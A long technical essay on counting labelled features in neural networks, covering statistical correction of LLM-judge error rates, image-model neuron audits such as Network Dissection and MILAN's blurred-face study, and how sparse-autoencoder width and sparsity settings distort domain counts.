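Multiplying out gives $q = F + (R - F)p$, and solving for the true share gives

$$p = \frac{q - F}{R - F}$$

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models that grade text.

If 200 of the 100,000 features in a dictionary concern biological weapons, a sorter with $R = 0.80$ and $F = 0.01$ accepts 160 of them and 998 of the other 99,800. It reports 1,158 features, nearly six times the true number, and 86% of them are false positives. If the auditor knows both error rates, the correction recovers the true share, $(0.01158 - 0.01)/0.79 = 0.002$, which is 200 features.

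Suppose $F$ falls to 0.008, perhaps because the provider has updated the judge. The sorter then accepts about 798 false features instead of 998, and the reported count drops from 1,158 to 958. This drop of 200 is as large as the whole domain, even though the model has not changed. An auditor who still corrects with the old value of 0.01 gets an estimate of minus 53 features. As *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) points out, the formula gives a negative, and so meaningless, answer whenever the observed share is below the assumed false-positive rate.

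The error in a domain count comes more from the domain's rarity than from a poor classifier. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used a classifier with a recall of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8% to look for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents. It flagged 26.1% of them, and correcting for its error rates raised this only to 26.5%, because flaws were common and the two kinds of error nearly balanced. In a domain with a true share of 0.2%, a classifier with the same error rates would flag about 6%, thirty times too much. This is also a reason to trust counts of broad domains more than counts of narrow ones. A false-positive rate of 1% would account for roughly a tenth of the 11,470 features that DeepSeek marked as safety-related, which is tolerable.

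The same arithmetic applies to content moderation. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates what fraction of views go to content that breaks its rules. When the true fraction is 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the detections false. Pinterest therefore tunes its prompts mainly to reduce false positives, even if that lowers recall somewhat. In one policy area, false-positive rates varied by about 7 percentage points across models and prompts, and recall varied by about 18, so changing the judge partway through an audit could seriously distort the count. A majority vote of three models matched the lowest false-positive rate among them and had higher recall than the two most cautious.

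### How many descriptions to check by hand

An auditor learns $R$ and $F$ by comparing the sorter's decisions with those of a person. The person should look at the passages that activate each component and not only at its description, since otherwise the correction covers the sorter's mistakes but not the labeller's. Dobi and colleagues give the approximate variance of the corrected share, here in the notation above:

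$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat{p}) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{q}) + p^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(\hat{R}) + (1-p)^2 \, \mathrm{Var}(\hat{F})}{(R - F)^2}$$

When $p$ is tiny, the $p^2$ factor almost eliminates the uncertainty about recall, while the uncertainty about false positives counts nearly in full. In the example, checking the sorter on 100 known weapons features leaves a standard error of about 10 features from recall. Checking it on 1,000 random non-members leaves a standard error of about 400 from false positives, so the 95% interval around the estimate of 200 is roughly ±780. Narrowing the interval to ±100 would take about 38,000 checks, even after correcting for the dictionary's finite size.

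An auditor can use fewer checks by reading the accepted descriptions directly. Checking all 1,158 would identify the 160 true members and remove every false one, leaving only the members that the sorter missed to estimate. In the example, these are 40 of the 98,842 rejected features, so a random sample of 3,000 rejected features would contain about one. If the sample contained none, the auditor could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 100 members remained, and so that the domain had between 160 and 260 features. This design takes just over 4,000 checks.

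An auditor can also sample the rejected features more efficiently than by drawing them uniformly at random. Pinterest samples items with a probability that rises with a risk score, then weights each item by the inverse of that probability to keep the estimate unbiased. For the same number of labels, its samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as uniform random samples. An auditor could use embedding similarity as the score, provided that every feature keeps some chance of selection. For a rare domain, a credible count therefore requires a person to check every feature the sorter accepted and a few thousand it rejected, concentrated near the edge of the domain.

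The rejected features matter most when the sorter reports zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a language-model judge that caught only about a fifth of the defects in a system of AI agents. Where the judge reported no defects, its output could not be used to bound the true rate. If a domain has five features and a sorter with a recall of 0.2 misses each one independently, it will report zero about a third of the time.

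### Comparing two counts

Many audits need only a difference, for example between a model before and after training. If the error rates are the same on both sides, the false positives cancel:

$$q_A - q_B = (R - F)(p_A - p_B)$$

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) derives this for comparisons between sets of molecules, and it also applies to features. If one model has 200 weapons features and another has 300, the sorter in the example will report 1,158 and 1,237. The difference of 79 is too small but has the right sign, and dividing it by 0.79 recovers the true difference of 100.

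The comparison between models depends on their error rates being equal, and there is good reason to expect that they won't be, because false positives tend to come from subjects next to the domain. Pinterest's reviewers typically find that the judge's false detections are borderline cases and seldom harmless content. Suppose the sorter wrongly accepts 15% of ordinary biology features and only 0.26% of everything else. $F$ is then 1% for a model with 5,000 biology features in its dictionary and 0.85% for a model with 4,000. The second model's weapons count is lower by about 150 because it has fewer biology features, although both models have the same weapons features.

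*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows with real data that correcting two models' scores with the same error rates can make a comparison worse. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but a language model judge put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both scores with one shared pair of error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was close to useless on Gemma's answers and somewhat better on Qwen's, so the shared correction amplified the mismatch. A method that used hand-labelled answers from each model separately correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the gap.

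Fiedler recommends reporting $R - F$ for each model, along with the difference between the two values, as a warning sign. This is not enough for rare domains. The sorter in the weapons example has an excellent $R - F$ of 0.79, and the change in $F$ that wiped out 200 features moves it by only 0.002. An auditor of a rare domain has to measure $F$ itself for each model or check all the accepted features from both models.

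### Error bars

Even with perfect sorting, a count needs an error bar. A dictionary's features are not independent, because the SAE learns them together and one labeller describes them all, so the binomial standard deviation is wrong here. For 100,000 features, each with a 0.2% chance of concerning weapons, that formula would give about 14.

The remedy is to treat the whole dictionary as the unit. Suppose an auditor trains five dictionaries on the same model, changing only the random starting values, and counts 160, 185, 200, 215 and 240 weapons features. The standard deviation is 30, about twice what the independence formula gives. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a method that can be adapted to this problem. To estimate how often reviews of a scientific paper overlap, it draws 82 papers at random with replacement, keeping all the pairs of reviews from each paper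 together. It then redraws the judge's error rates to reflect their uncertainty, applies the Rogan–Gladen formula, and repeats the whole procedure 10,000 times. For a domain count, the auditor would resample dictionaries instead of papers.

Whether an auditor needs more dictionaries or more models depends on the claim. With several dictionaries for each of two models, an auditor can show that the models differ. Attributing the difference to a training method requires several models per method, because two models trained the same way may also differ by chance. An auditor with one dictionary for one model can report a count, but can't estimate how much it would change if someone repeated the work.

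### Many domains, one definition

Auditors usually look at more than one domain. If someone compares two models on 50 unrelated domains and treats any result with a p-value below 0.05 as real, there is a 92% chance of at least one false alarm even if the models do not differ. The tool by Yan and colleagues can show 53 categories in each of 26 layers, or 1,378 counts, so testing them all at the same threshold would produce about 69 false alarms on average if the models did not differ. The standard safeguard, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with 50 domains a result would need a p-value below 0.001. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected fraction of false alarms among the domains it flags, so it suits a first screening.

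A strict significance threshold also requires a minimum number of dictionaries. One simple test randomly reassigns the dictionaries to the two models and measures how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one. With five dictionaries per model, there are 252 ways to divide them, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. Passing a threshold of 0.001 takes at least seven dictionaries per model, however large the difference is.

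These corrections account only for the tests an auditor reports. Someone who tries three keyword lists, two judge prompts and a few similarity thresholds, then reports the version with the clearest result, has run many more tests than the report shows. Before seeing any counts, the auditor should therefore define the domain, including whether vaccines, biodefence policy and features for refusing dangerous requests belong to it. The auditor should also fix the exact prompt, judge version, layers, statistic and planned comparison at that stage. If the definition has to change later, the auditor should re-sort the old descriptions under the new one, as Pinterest does with past content when its policies change. An unexpected group of features is still worth following up, but the auditor should test any new definition on a dictionary that played no part in suggesting it.

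## Audits of image models that counted neurons

Researchers first counted labelled components in image models, where labels are easier to check. A neuron in a convolutional network, the standard design for image recognition in the 2010s, outputs one number at each position in the image. If someone has outlined the lamps in a photograph, a researcher can lay the neuron's output over the outlines and see how well the two match.

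### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, turned this comparison into a way of labelling a whole network. They assembled a collection of images with labels for 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts of objects, textures and colours, most of them marked down to the pixel. For each neuron $k$, they set a threshold that its output exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the collection. Let $M_k(x)$ be the region of image $x$ where the neuron is above its threshold, and $L_c(x)$ the region that carries the label for concept $c$. The score is the overlap between the two regions, divided by the total area they cover:

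$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

If a neuron is active on 100 pixels, lamps cover 150 pixels, and 50 pixels belong to both, the score for "lamp" is 50/200, or 0.25. The neuron gets the label of its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04. This threshold is low, but other thresholds gave the same ranking of networks.

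To compare networks, Bau and colleagues counted the concepts that had at least one detector. Ten lamp neurons count once, much as they would in the count of distinct concepts $K_\tau$. Because the list of concepts is fixed, no sorter has to interpret free text, but a neuron that responds to something missing from the list is not counted. The automatic labels were also imperfect. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, human raters accepted 71% of them, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels.

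In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) counted the concepts for which networks of different designs had detectors. ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to classify scenes had detectors for more concepts than networks trained to classify objects, perhaps because recognising a scene involves recognising many objects. When the researchers divided the count by the number of neurons in the layer, however, VGG came first. They preferred the undivided count as a measure of how many concepts a network covers, but acknowledged that it might favour large networks. When they widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 neurons, accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point, yet many more concepts had detectors. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and 2,048 neurons, added few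 new concepts.

A more serious problem with using the count to measure what a network knows is that it can fall sharply while the network's abilities stay the same. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 outputs of an AlexNet layer, which replaces each output with a mixture of all of them. This loses no information, because the next layer can undo the rotation and produce the same answers, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers on a rotated version and reached 51.7% accuracy, against 51.9% without the rotation. Ordinary training can have a similar effect. Batch normalisation, a common technique for speeding up training, greatly reduced the number of detectors and slightly raised accuracy. SAEs should be less vulnerable, since they look for directions that need not line up with neurons.

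The results over the course of training are more encouraging. In an AlexNet learning to classify scenes, detectors for objects and their parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each. Training runs that started from different random weights ended with similar counts. Individual neurons were less stable, so the total can stay steady while many neurons change concept. Two neurons responded to roads before they became detectors for cars and aeroplanes. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier on scenes, only 139 of the 256 neurons in one layer kept their concept, and 135 did when a scene classifier was retrained on objects.

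The counts also reflected the training data in at least one clear case. A network trained to add colour to greyscale photographs never received a colour image as input, and it had almost no colour detectors. The counts were less closely related to performance. Networks with more object detectors tended to do better on new classification tasks, but much of this pattern came from the gap between networks trained with and without human labels. The best network for recognising human actions, a ResNet trained on objects, had fewer object detectors than the same design trained on scenes.

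### Whether the labelled neurons matter

These counts do not show that a network uses its labelled neurons. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) responded to earlier evidence that neurons specialised for one class contribute little. Deleting a single neuron barely reduced average accuracy, but it could noticeably reduce accuracy on particular classes.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) deleted the neurons that mattered most for each class in a scene classifier. For ski resorts, the top four neurons had labels related to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing them lowered accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the top 20 of the layer's 512 neurons lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, but barely changed accuracy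 across all 365 scene classes. The other classes followed the same pattern.

These experiments are good evidence that labelled neurons affect a classifier's output. They also show a weakness of counting by subject, because an auditor who searched the labels for "ski resort" would have missed the neurons for snow and trees that the classifier used. By analogy, a language model's ability to answer questions about a weapon might depend largely on features for chemistry, engineering and logistics, which a sorter would not place in the weapons domain.

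### The blurred-face audit

The closest precedent for a domain count in a sensitive domain comes from Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. They built a labeller called MILAN that writes free text, so it can describe things that are not on any fixed list. For each neuron, MILAN takes the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. Call this set $E$. MILAN then searches for the description $d$ with the highest value of

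$$\log p(d \mid E) - \lambda \log p(d)$$

The first term is high if a person would probably describe these regions with $d$. The second term penalises phrases that people would use for almost any neuron, and $\lambda$, set to 0.2, controls the size of the penalty. MILAN learned both probabilities from about 60,000 descriptions that people wrote for 20,000 neurons.

The sensitive subject was human faces. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) had found faces in 17% of the 1.4 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard training collection, even though only three of its 1,000 categories are kinds of people. They used detection software and paid workers to locate the faces, then blurred the faces and trained networks on the altered photographs. Hernandez and colleagues wanted to know whether such networks still learn to respond to faces.

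They used MILAN to describe a selection of neurons in 12 of the blurred-data networks, and the same neurons in networks of the same designs trained on ordinary ImageNet. They picked out every description that contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth", and inspected those neurons by hand. They used only unblurred images to find what each neuron responds to, so a difference in the count could not come from showing the two groups of networks different kinds of faces.

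The ordinary networks had 213 face neurons, and the networks trained on blurred data had 142, a third fewer. Hernandez and colleagues concluded that blurring reduces the number of face neurons without eliminating them. Several of the 142 seemed to respond mainly, though not exclusively, to female faces or to Asian faces.

So many may have survived for several reasons. Blurring removes only part of the information in a face, and ImageNet contains many animals whose faces Yang and colleagues left sharp. They also missed some human faces, about one per 50 images in categories chosen because errors were likely. Whatever the cause, the audit is good evidence that the model has these neurons, since people looked at the images behind each match. Arguably its most useful finding, the neurons for female and Asian faces, came from reading the list rather than from the total.

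### Testing the inference from 213 to 142

The claim about change needs more care. If face neurons were independent events, the standard error of the difference would be about $\sqrt{213 + 142} \approx 18.8$. The drop of 71 would be 3.8 standard errors, which chance would almost never produce.

But neurons in one network, like features in one dictionary, are not independent, so the proper unit of analysis is the pair of networks, of which there are 12. The average drop is 71/12, or about 5.9 neurons per pair. This would be significant at the 5% level in a paired t-test only if the standard deviation of the 12 differences were below about 9.3. The total would be convincing if it came from a modest drop in every pair, but not if it came from a large drop in one design and small changes in both directions in the others. The totals alone don't show which of these happened, so Hernandez and colleagues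 were right to plot the change for each design. Even the pairs may not be fully independent, since the networks that Yang and colleagues trained include four versions of VGG and five of ResNet.

The networks in each pair also differed in more than blurring. Yang and colleagues had trained networks on both original and blurred images with a single procedure, but Hernandez and colleagues used the standard versions of the ordinary networks from torchvision, a public software library. Some of the drop could therefore reflect different training settings. This is a real possibility because batch normalisation strongly affected the counts in Network Dissection.

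The counts are also uncertain because the keyword search may miss face neurons. Inspecting the matches by hand removes false ones, such as a neuron for dog noses, but it cannot recover a face neuron that MILAN described in other words. In one documented failure, people described a neuron as responding to "the crowd" and MILAN described it as "Athletes", which none of the five keywords would find. If both groups of networks had 355 face neurons, and MILAN used one of the keywords for 60% of them in the ordinary networks but 40% in the others, the counts would be 213 and 142, as reported. Nobody measured how these rates differ, though there is no particular reason to expect a gap that large.

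Later tests raise some doubts about MILAN's accuracy. In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) used an image generator to draw pictures from each description, then measured how often the neuron responded more strongly to these pictures than to control images. A random description should score about 0.5. Across six networks, MILAN averaged between 0.44 and 0.65, while the best rival labeller for each network averaged between 0.85 and 0.96. MILAN scored low partly because it often writes vague phrases like "similar patterns", which are hard to draw. Descriptions of faces are more concrete and may be more reliable than these averages suggest, but someone repeating the audit today should still use a better labeller.

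The audit probably detected the effect of blurring. The count moved in the expected direction, and the researchers held the test images fixed. But they knew in advance which networks had trained on blurred faces. A harder test would be to give an auditor a single unfamiliar network and ask whether its training data was blurred. Differences between network designs could easily hide the effect in that test, because the averages were close, at about 18 and 12 face neurons per network.

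### Whether fewer face neurons meant less ability with faces

Hernandez and colleagues did not measure how well either group of networks recognises faces, but Yang and colleagues had already run a closely related test. They further trained networks pretrained on original or blurred ImageNet, using 5,000 portraits, and tested them on attributes such as smiling and wearing glasses. The scores are mean average precision in percent, where higher is better.

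| Design | Original images | Blurred faces |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| ShuffleNet | 55.6 | 52.5 |
| ResNet18 | 51.7 | 51.8 |
| ResNet34 | 55.6 | 56.5 |
| ResNet50 | 42.8 | 50.9 |
| VGG11 | 56.0 | 57.4 |
| VGG13 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| MobileNet | 49.4 | 49.9 |

After training on blurred faces, five of the eight designs did about as well or slightly better, ResNet50 did much better, and two did clearly worse. The average is between 53 and 54 in both columns. On these figures alone, the models had a third fewer face neurons but no general loss of ability on a task that is entirely about faces.

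This is weaker evidence against the count than it looks. Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks may have learned about faces during the extra training on portraits, in which case the test reveals little about what they had learned before that training. The ResNet50 result is also odd, because the network did worse after pretraining on original images than with no pretraining. The possibility of quick relearning still matters to an auditor, because if 5,000 portraits are enough to make up the difference, a low count before the extra training gives little assurance about what the network could do afterwards.

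### Deleting neurons that respond to text

Hernandez and colleagues did connect descriptions to behaviour in another experiment, on images containing text. They trained a ResNet18 to recognise ten kinds of object from 1,000 images each. Half of the images had the object's name written in the top-left corner, so the network could classify them using the text instead of the object. In the test images, the text named a random object, usually the wrong one. The network got 58.8% of these right, compared with 69.9% of images without misleading text.

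Of the 1,024 neurons that MILAN described, 300 had descriptions that contained "text", "word" or "letter". The researchers deleted each of these neurons individually and measured how much accuracy fell on non-misleading images. They then deleted the neurons cumulatively, starting with those whose deletion had reduced accuracy least. Deleting 13 raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. When they applied the same procedure to all neurons, the gain was less than one point. The descriptions therefore provided information about the network's behaviour that the ranking alone did not.

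The 4.9-point gain is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used misleading images to decide how many neurons to delete. When they chose the number without those images, the gain was 3.1 points. Even the larger gain closes less than half of the 11.1-point gap. The total of 300 neurons is also a poor guide to the size of the problem, since deleting 13 was enough for the reported gain. Photographs often contain signs and labels, so an auditor would need the same count from a network trained without the added names to know how many of the 300 neurons were due to those names.

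A related experiment deleted neurons according to the wording of their descriptions. In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, deleting the neurons whose descriptions had the most adjectives hurt accuracy much faster than deleting neurons at random. Deleting neurons whose descriptions combined very different things, such as dog faces and cupcakes, hurt accuracy less than random deletion. However, adjectives were most common in the early layers, so the adjective result may depend as much on a neuron's layer as on what it responds to.

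### SemanticLens

SemanticLens, the method of Dreyer and colleagues, replaces written descriptions with positions in a shared space. For each neuron $k$, it collects the image patches $E_k$ that activate the neuron most and passes them through CLIP or a similar model. CLIP is an embedding model for images as well as text, so a picture of a palm tree and the words "palm tree" end up close together. The neuron's position is the average over its patches, where $\mathcal{F}$ stands for the CLIP-type model:

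$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|} \sum_{x \in E_k} \mathcal{F}(x)$$

In the ImageNet experiments, about 30 patches per neuron were enough to give each neuron a stable position. An auditor can then search for neurons near a phrase or a picture without first having a labeller describe every neuron.

Positions also make it possible to compare two models without labels. If model $A$ has the set of neuron positions $V_A$ and model $B$ has $V_B$, the similarity of $A$ to $B$ is

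$$S_{A \to B} = \frac{1}{|V_A|} \sum_{\vartheta \in V_A} \max_{\vartheta' \in V_B} \mathrm{sim}(\vartheta, \vartheta')$$

The score $S_{A \to B}$ is the average quality of the matches between each neuron in $A$ and the most similar neuron in $B$. It measures how much of what $A$ represents is also in $B$, and it can differ from $S_{B \to A}$ if $B$ represents everything in $A$ and more. It doesn't compare how many neurons each model has for a feature, since one face neuron in $B$ can match fifty in $A$.

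The average can also hide the loss of a small domain. Suppose $A$ has 2,000 neurons, 20 of them for faces, and $B$ has none for faces. If the best matches for those 20 neurons drop from 0.9 to 0.6, the overall score falls by only 0.003. An auditor interested in faces should therefore identify the face neurons and average over them alone.

Dreyer and colleagues used the method to compare two versions of ResNet50, one trained more extensively than the other. The less trained version used a general mop-like concept to recognise both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a coat like a mop. The more trained version had a separate concept for the Komondor and more specific concepts for the fur of other breeds. A count of dog neurons could therefore rise with more training even though both versions recognise the same categories.

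For audits, SemanticLens sorts neurons by whether a model ought to be using them. The auditor writes one list of valid concepts for a task and another of spurious ones, meaning concepts that happen to go with the right answer in the training data but should not affect it. Each neuron gets a score for its closest match on each list, after subtracting its similarity to an empty text $\vartheta_\varnothing$:

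$$a_k^{\text{valid}} = \max_{v \in \text{valid}} \left[ \mathrm{sim}(v, \vartheta_k) - \mathrm{sim}(\vartheta_\varnothing, \vartheta_k) \right]$$

The spurious score has the same form. A neuron that matches neither list is unexpected, and a person should look at it. Dreyer and colleagues then compute contribution scores, which keep irrelevant neurons from being flagged.

An audit of how a ResNet50 recognises an ox found neurons for palm trees, carts and Indian people, all of which often appear in photographs of oxen. The model was then tested on generated images that contained these things but no ox. It rarely mistook an image for an ox when only one of them was present. When all three were present, "ox" was among its top five answers for more than half of the images. The neurons did affect the model's behaviour, but testing one concept at a time would have made the problem look minor.

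The medical audit examined a VGG-16 network that classifies skin lesions as melanoma or not. The valid concepts came from a checklist that dermatologists use, covering asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and change over time. The spurious ones included rulers, sticking plasters, hair and reddened skin. The network had learned some valid concepts, such as the blue-white veil typical of melanoma. It also relied heavily on reddened skin and plasters as signs that a lesion was not melanoma, and slightly on rulers as a sign that it was.

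Dreyer and colleagues tried two repairs. In one, they deleted the 40 neurons with spurious labels from the 512 in the second-to-last layer. In the other, they removed training images with the artefacts and retrained the network while pasting artefacts onto images at random, so that the artefacts no longer predicted the answer. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images, with accuracy on melanoma rising from 71.4% to 72.8%.

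The difference appeared when they added artefacts to the test images. After the deletion, a reddish tint still cut accuracy on non-melanoma images by more than 20%, and only retraining made the network much less sensitive. The deletion had reduced the count of neurons with spurious labels in that layer to zero, but the network still used the same misleading cues, presumably through neurons whose labels didn't reveal this.

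## How the feature dictionary changes the count

The audits of image models counted neurons, and a network has a definite number of neurons but not of SAE features. Whoever trains the SAE chooses how many features the dictionary will have, how many can be active at once and how long training lasts. Each of these choices can change a domain count even when the model stays the same.

Suppose an auditor has two dictionaries for the same layer of one model. The small one has 16,000 features, 20 of them about biological weapons. The large one has 128,000, with 300 about biological weapons. The domain count is fifteen times higher in the large dictionary. Dividing by the total only partly corrects for this, because the domain share also rises, from 0.125% to 0.234%. If the two figures came from two companies' models, an auditor might report that biological weapons make up almost twice as large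 a share of what the second model has learned.

Dividing by the total works only if every subject gains features in proportion to the dictionary's width. Suppose instead that a subject's count grows as a power of the width $N$, with constants $c$ and $b$:

$$C(N) = c\,N^{b} \qquad \text{so} \qquad S(N) = c\,N^{\,b-1}$$

A subject's share of the features stays the same as the dictionary widens only when $b = 1$. In the example, $b = \ln 15 / \ln 8 \approx 1.3$, so the share grows. Another subject with $b = 0.7$ that began with 160 features, or 1% of the small dictionary, would have about 686 in the large one, and its share would fall to 0.54%. The larger dictionary would nearly double the first subject's share and nearly halve the second's, with no change in the model.

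### Splitting and absorption

As a dictionary grows, feature counts rise faster for some subjects than for others, partly because some broad features divide into narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in the dictionary of 1 million features, two in the dictionary of 4 million and eleven in the dictionary of 34 million. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake features with no counterpart near San Francisco in the smallest. Rescaling can't correct for such a group, because its count in the smallest dictionary is zero.

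An auditor can measure splitting with labelled text. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a simple classifier to detect a concept from the single most useful feature, then from the best two, and so on. If adding a feature raised the classifier's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) by more than 0.03, they treated the concept as split. In one Gemma dictionary, words that begin with L had two features, one for the capital letter and one for the lower-case letter. This kind of splitting does little harm to a reader, who can easily see that the two features belong together, but it doubles the count for that concept.

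Chanin and colleagues also found a less visible problem, which they named absorption. A dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had a feature that seemed to detect words beginning with S but did not fire on "short". A second feature, which fired on "short" and its variants, had a small component of "starts with S" in its direction. It fired strongly enough on "short" to supply about as much of that information as the general feature normally would. Switching off the second feature damaged the model's ability to spell the word, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" component from it.

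The sparsity penalty causes this. Since "short" always begins with S, an accurate dictionary would need two active features to represent it, one for the word and one for the letter. If the word's feature also represents the letter, only one needs to be active, and the activations are reconstructed equally well. Chanin and colleagues showed the effect with artificial data built from four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently. But when the second occurred only with the first, the SAE learned a version of the first that switched off whenever the second was present.

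In real models they measured how often this happens by comparing the SAE with a linear probe trained directly on the activations:

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{words on which another feature has absorbed the concept}}{\text{words that the probe classifies correctly}}$$

Absorption appeared in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it excludes cases where several features share the absorbed concept or where the general feature fires weakly.

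In a weapons audit, a feature described as "biological weapons" might not fire on text about anthrax because an anthrax feature had absorbed the concept. The labeller would probably describe the anthrax feature as "anthrax", and a sorter selecting weapons features might reject it. The total weighted by firing rate, $A$, would also fall, because one feature would be active on an anthrax passage instead of two. Absorption may be one reason Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries.

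### The sparsity setting

Two dictionaries of the same width can still differ in L0, the number of features active on an average token. Some SAE designs set L0 directly, and others control it through a penalty $\lambda$ on using features. Researchers have usually treated L0 as a trade-off, where a lower value gives a simpler code but a less accurate reconstruction. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, and that an SAE trained with the wrong one learns the wrong features.

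Their clearest evidence comes from artificial activations made from 50 known features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 5, every feature it learned was mixed with others that tended to occur alongside it. With an L0 of 18, many features were correct but others were mixtures. Reconstruction error didn't reveal the problem, because at an L0 of 5 the SAE with the wrong features had a lower error (2.73) than one built from the true features (4.88).

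Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect test. In a good dictionary, most feature directions should have almost no overlap with any given activation, because most concepts are absent from any given text. They therefore look for the L0 that minimizes this overlap. For Gemma 2 2B, it matched the L0 at which the features best detected known concepts. By this standard, most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

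If that is right, many public dictionaries contain features that mix related subjects, such as anthrax and ordinary disease outbreaks. Each feature gets only one description, which determines whether it is counted, as with neurons that have several meanings. A low L0 also increases splitting and absorption, so it can raise the count in one domain and lower it in another.

### Whether there is a correct set of features

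These problems would matter less if a large enough dictionary produced a fixed list of basic features, because auditors could then agree to count those. To be canonical, such a list would have to be unique, complete and made of features that do not divide further. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) looked for one in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* and did not find it.

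One test of completeness moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones and measured the effect on reconstruction. An added feature improved the reconstruction if it carried information the smaller dictionary lacked, and worsened it if it duplicated information already there. For GPT-2, a dictionary of 1,536 features had 657 with no close match in a dictionary of 768, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure". The larger dictionary had therefore done more than split the smaller one's features into finer ones.

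Features in large dictionaries could often be divided too. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the feature directions of a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 features, and it broke each feature into a combination of simpler parts, drawn from a set of 2,304. A feature for Albert Einstein combined parts for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words starting with a capital E. The second SAE used an average of four parts per feature, though the parts accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions. The parts also resembled the features of small dictionaries, which suggests that large dictionaries contain many compounds of simpler features.

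Sparsity favours features that represent combinations of concepts, because fewer features then need to be active at once. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a small dictionary can cover them with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have a separate feature for each of the nine combinations, so only one needs to be active. This could badly distort a count of weapons features. Suppose a small dictionary has features for five pathogens and four activities (growing, storing, transporting and releasing). A sorter might count none of these nine as being about weapons. A large dictionary with a feature for each combination would have twenty, including "releasing anthrax", and the sorter might count most of them. The weapons domain would appear to go from absent to well represented, although both dictionaries describe the same information.

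The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026). In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they argue that basic features do exist and that SAEs find the most common ones first. On this theory, a larger dictionary keeps the common features and adds rarer ones. They trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 features on two embedding models. About 70% of the features in the 4,096-feature dictionaries had a close match in every larger dictionary. The larger dictionaries also had about as many broad features as the small ones, along with a longer tail of specific ones.

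They also found that a broad feature lost to splitting can return. A feature for words beginning with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, then recovered at the largest widths. The dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs as many active features as the largest. This suggests that some splitting comes from an L0 that is too low, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work would predict. It may also explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose GPT-2 dictionaries all had an L0 of roughly 35 to 44, whatever their width.

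These results may not apply to chatbots, because they come from embedding models, which do not generate text. Even if the theory holds for language models, it doesn't make counts comparable between dictionaries of different widths. A large dictionary would contain both broad features and their subdivisions, as the 131,072-feature dictionary did with food, potatoes and hash browns. A subject with many named subdivisions would therefore still gain features faster than one with few as the dictionary grows. The theory gives more support to claims that a feature is present, since a common feature found in a small dictionary is likely to appear in a larger one.

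### How many features one concept occupies

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, propose a measure of how widely an SAE spreads a single concept. Let $A_{c,k}$ be the average activation of feature $k$ on examples of concept $c$. Dividing by the sum over all features gives the fraction of the concept's activation that falls on each one:

$$B_{c,k} = \frac{A_{c,k}}{\sum_{k'} A_{c,k'}}$$

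The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these fractions:

$$\mathrm{EffFeat}(c) = \exp\left(-\sum_k B_{c,k} \log B_{c,k}\right)$$

If four features share the activation equally, the result is 4. If one feature has 97% of it and three others have 1% each, the result is about 1.2, so the measure gives little weight to features that barely respond.

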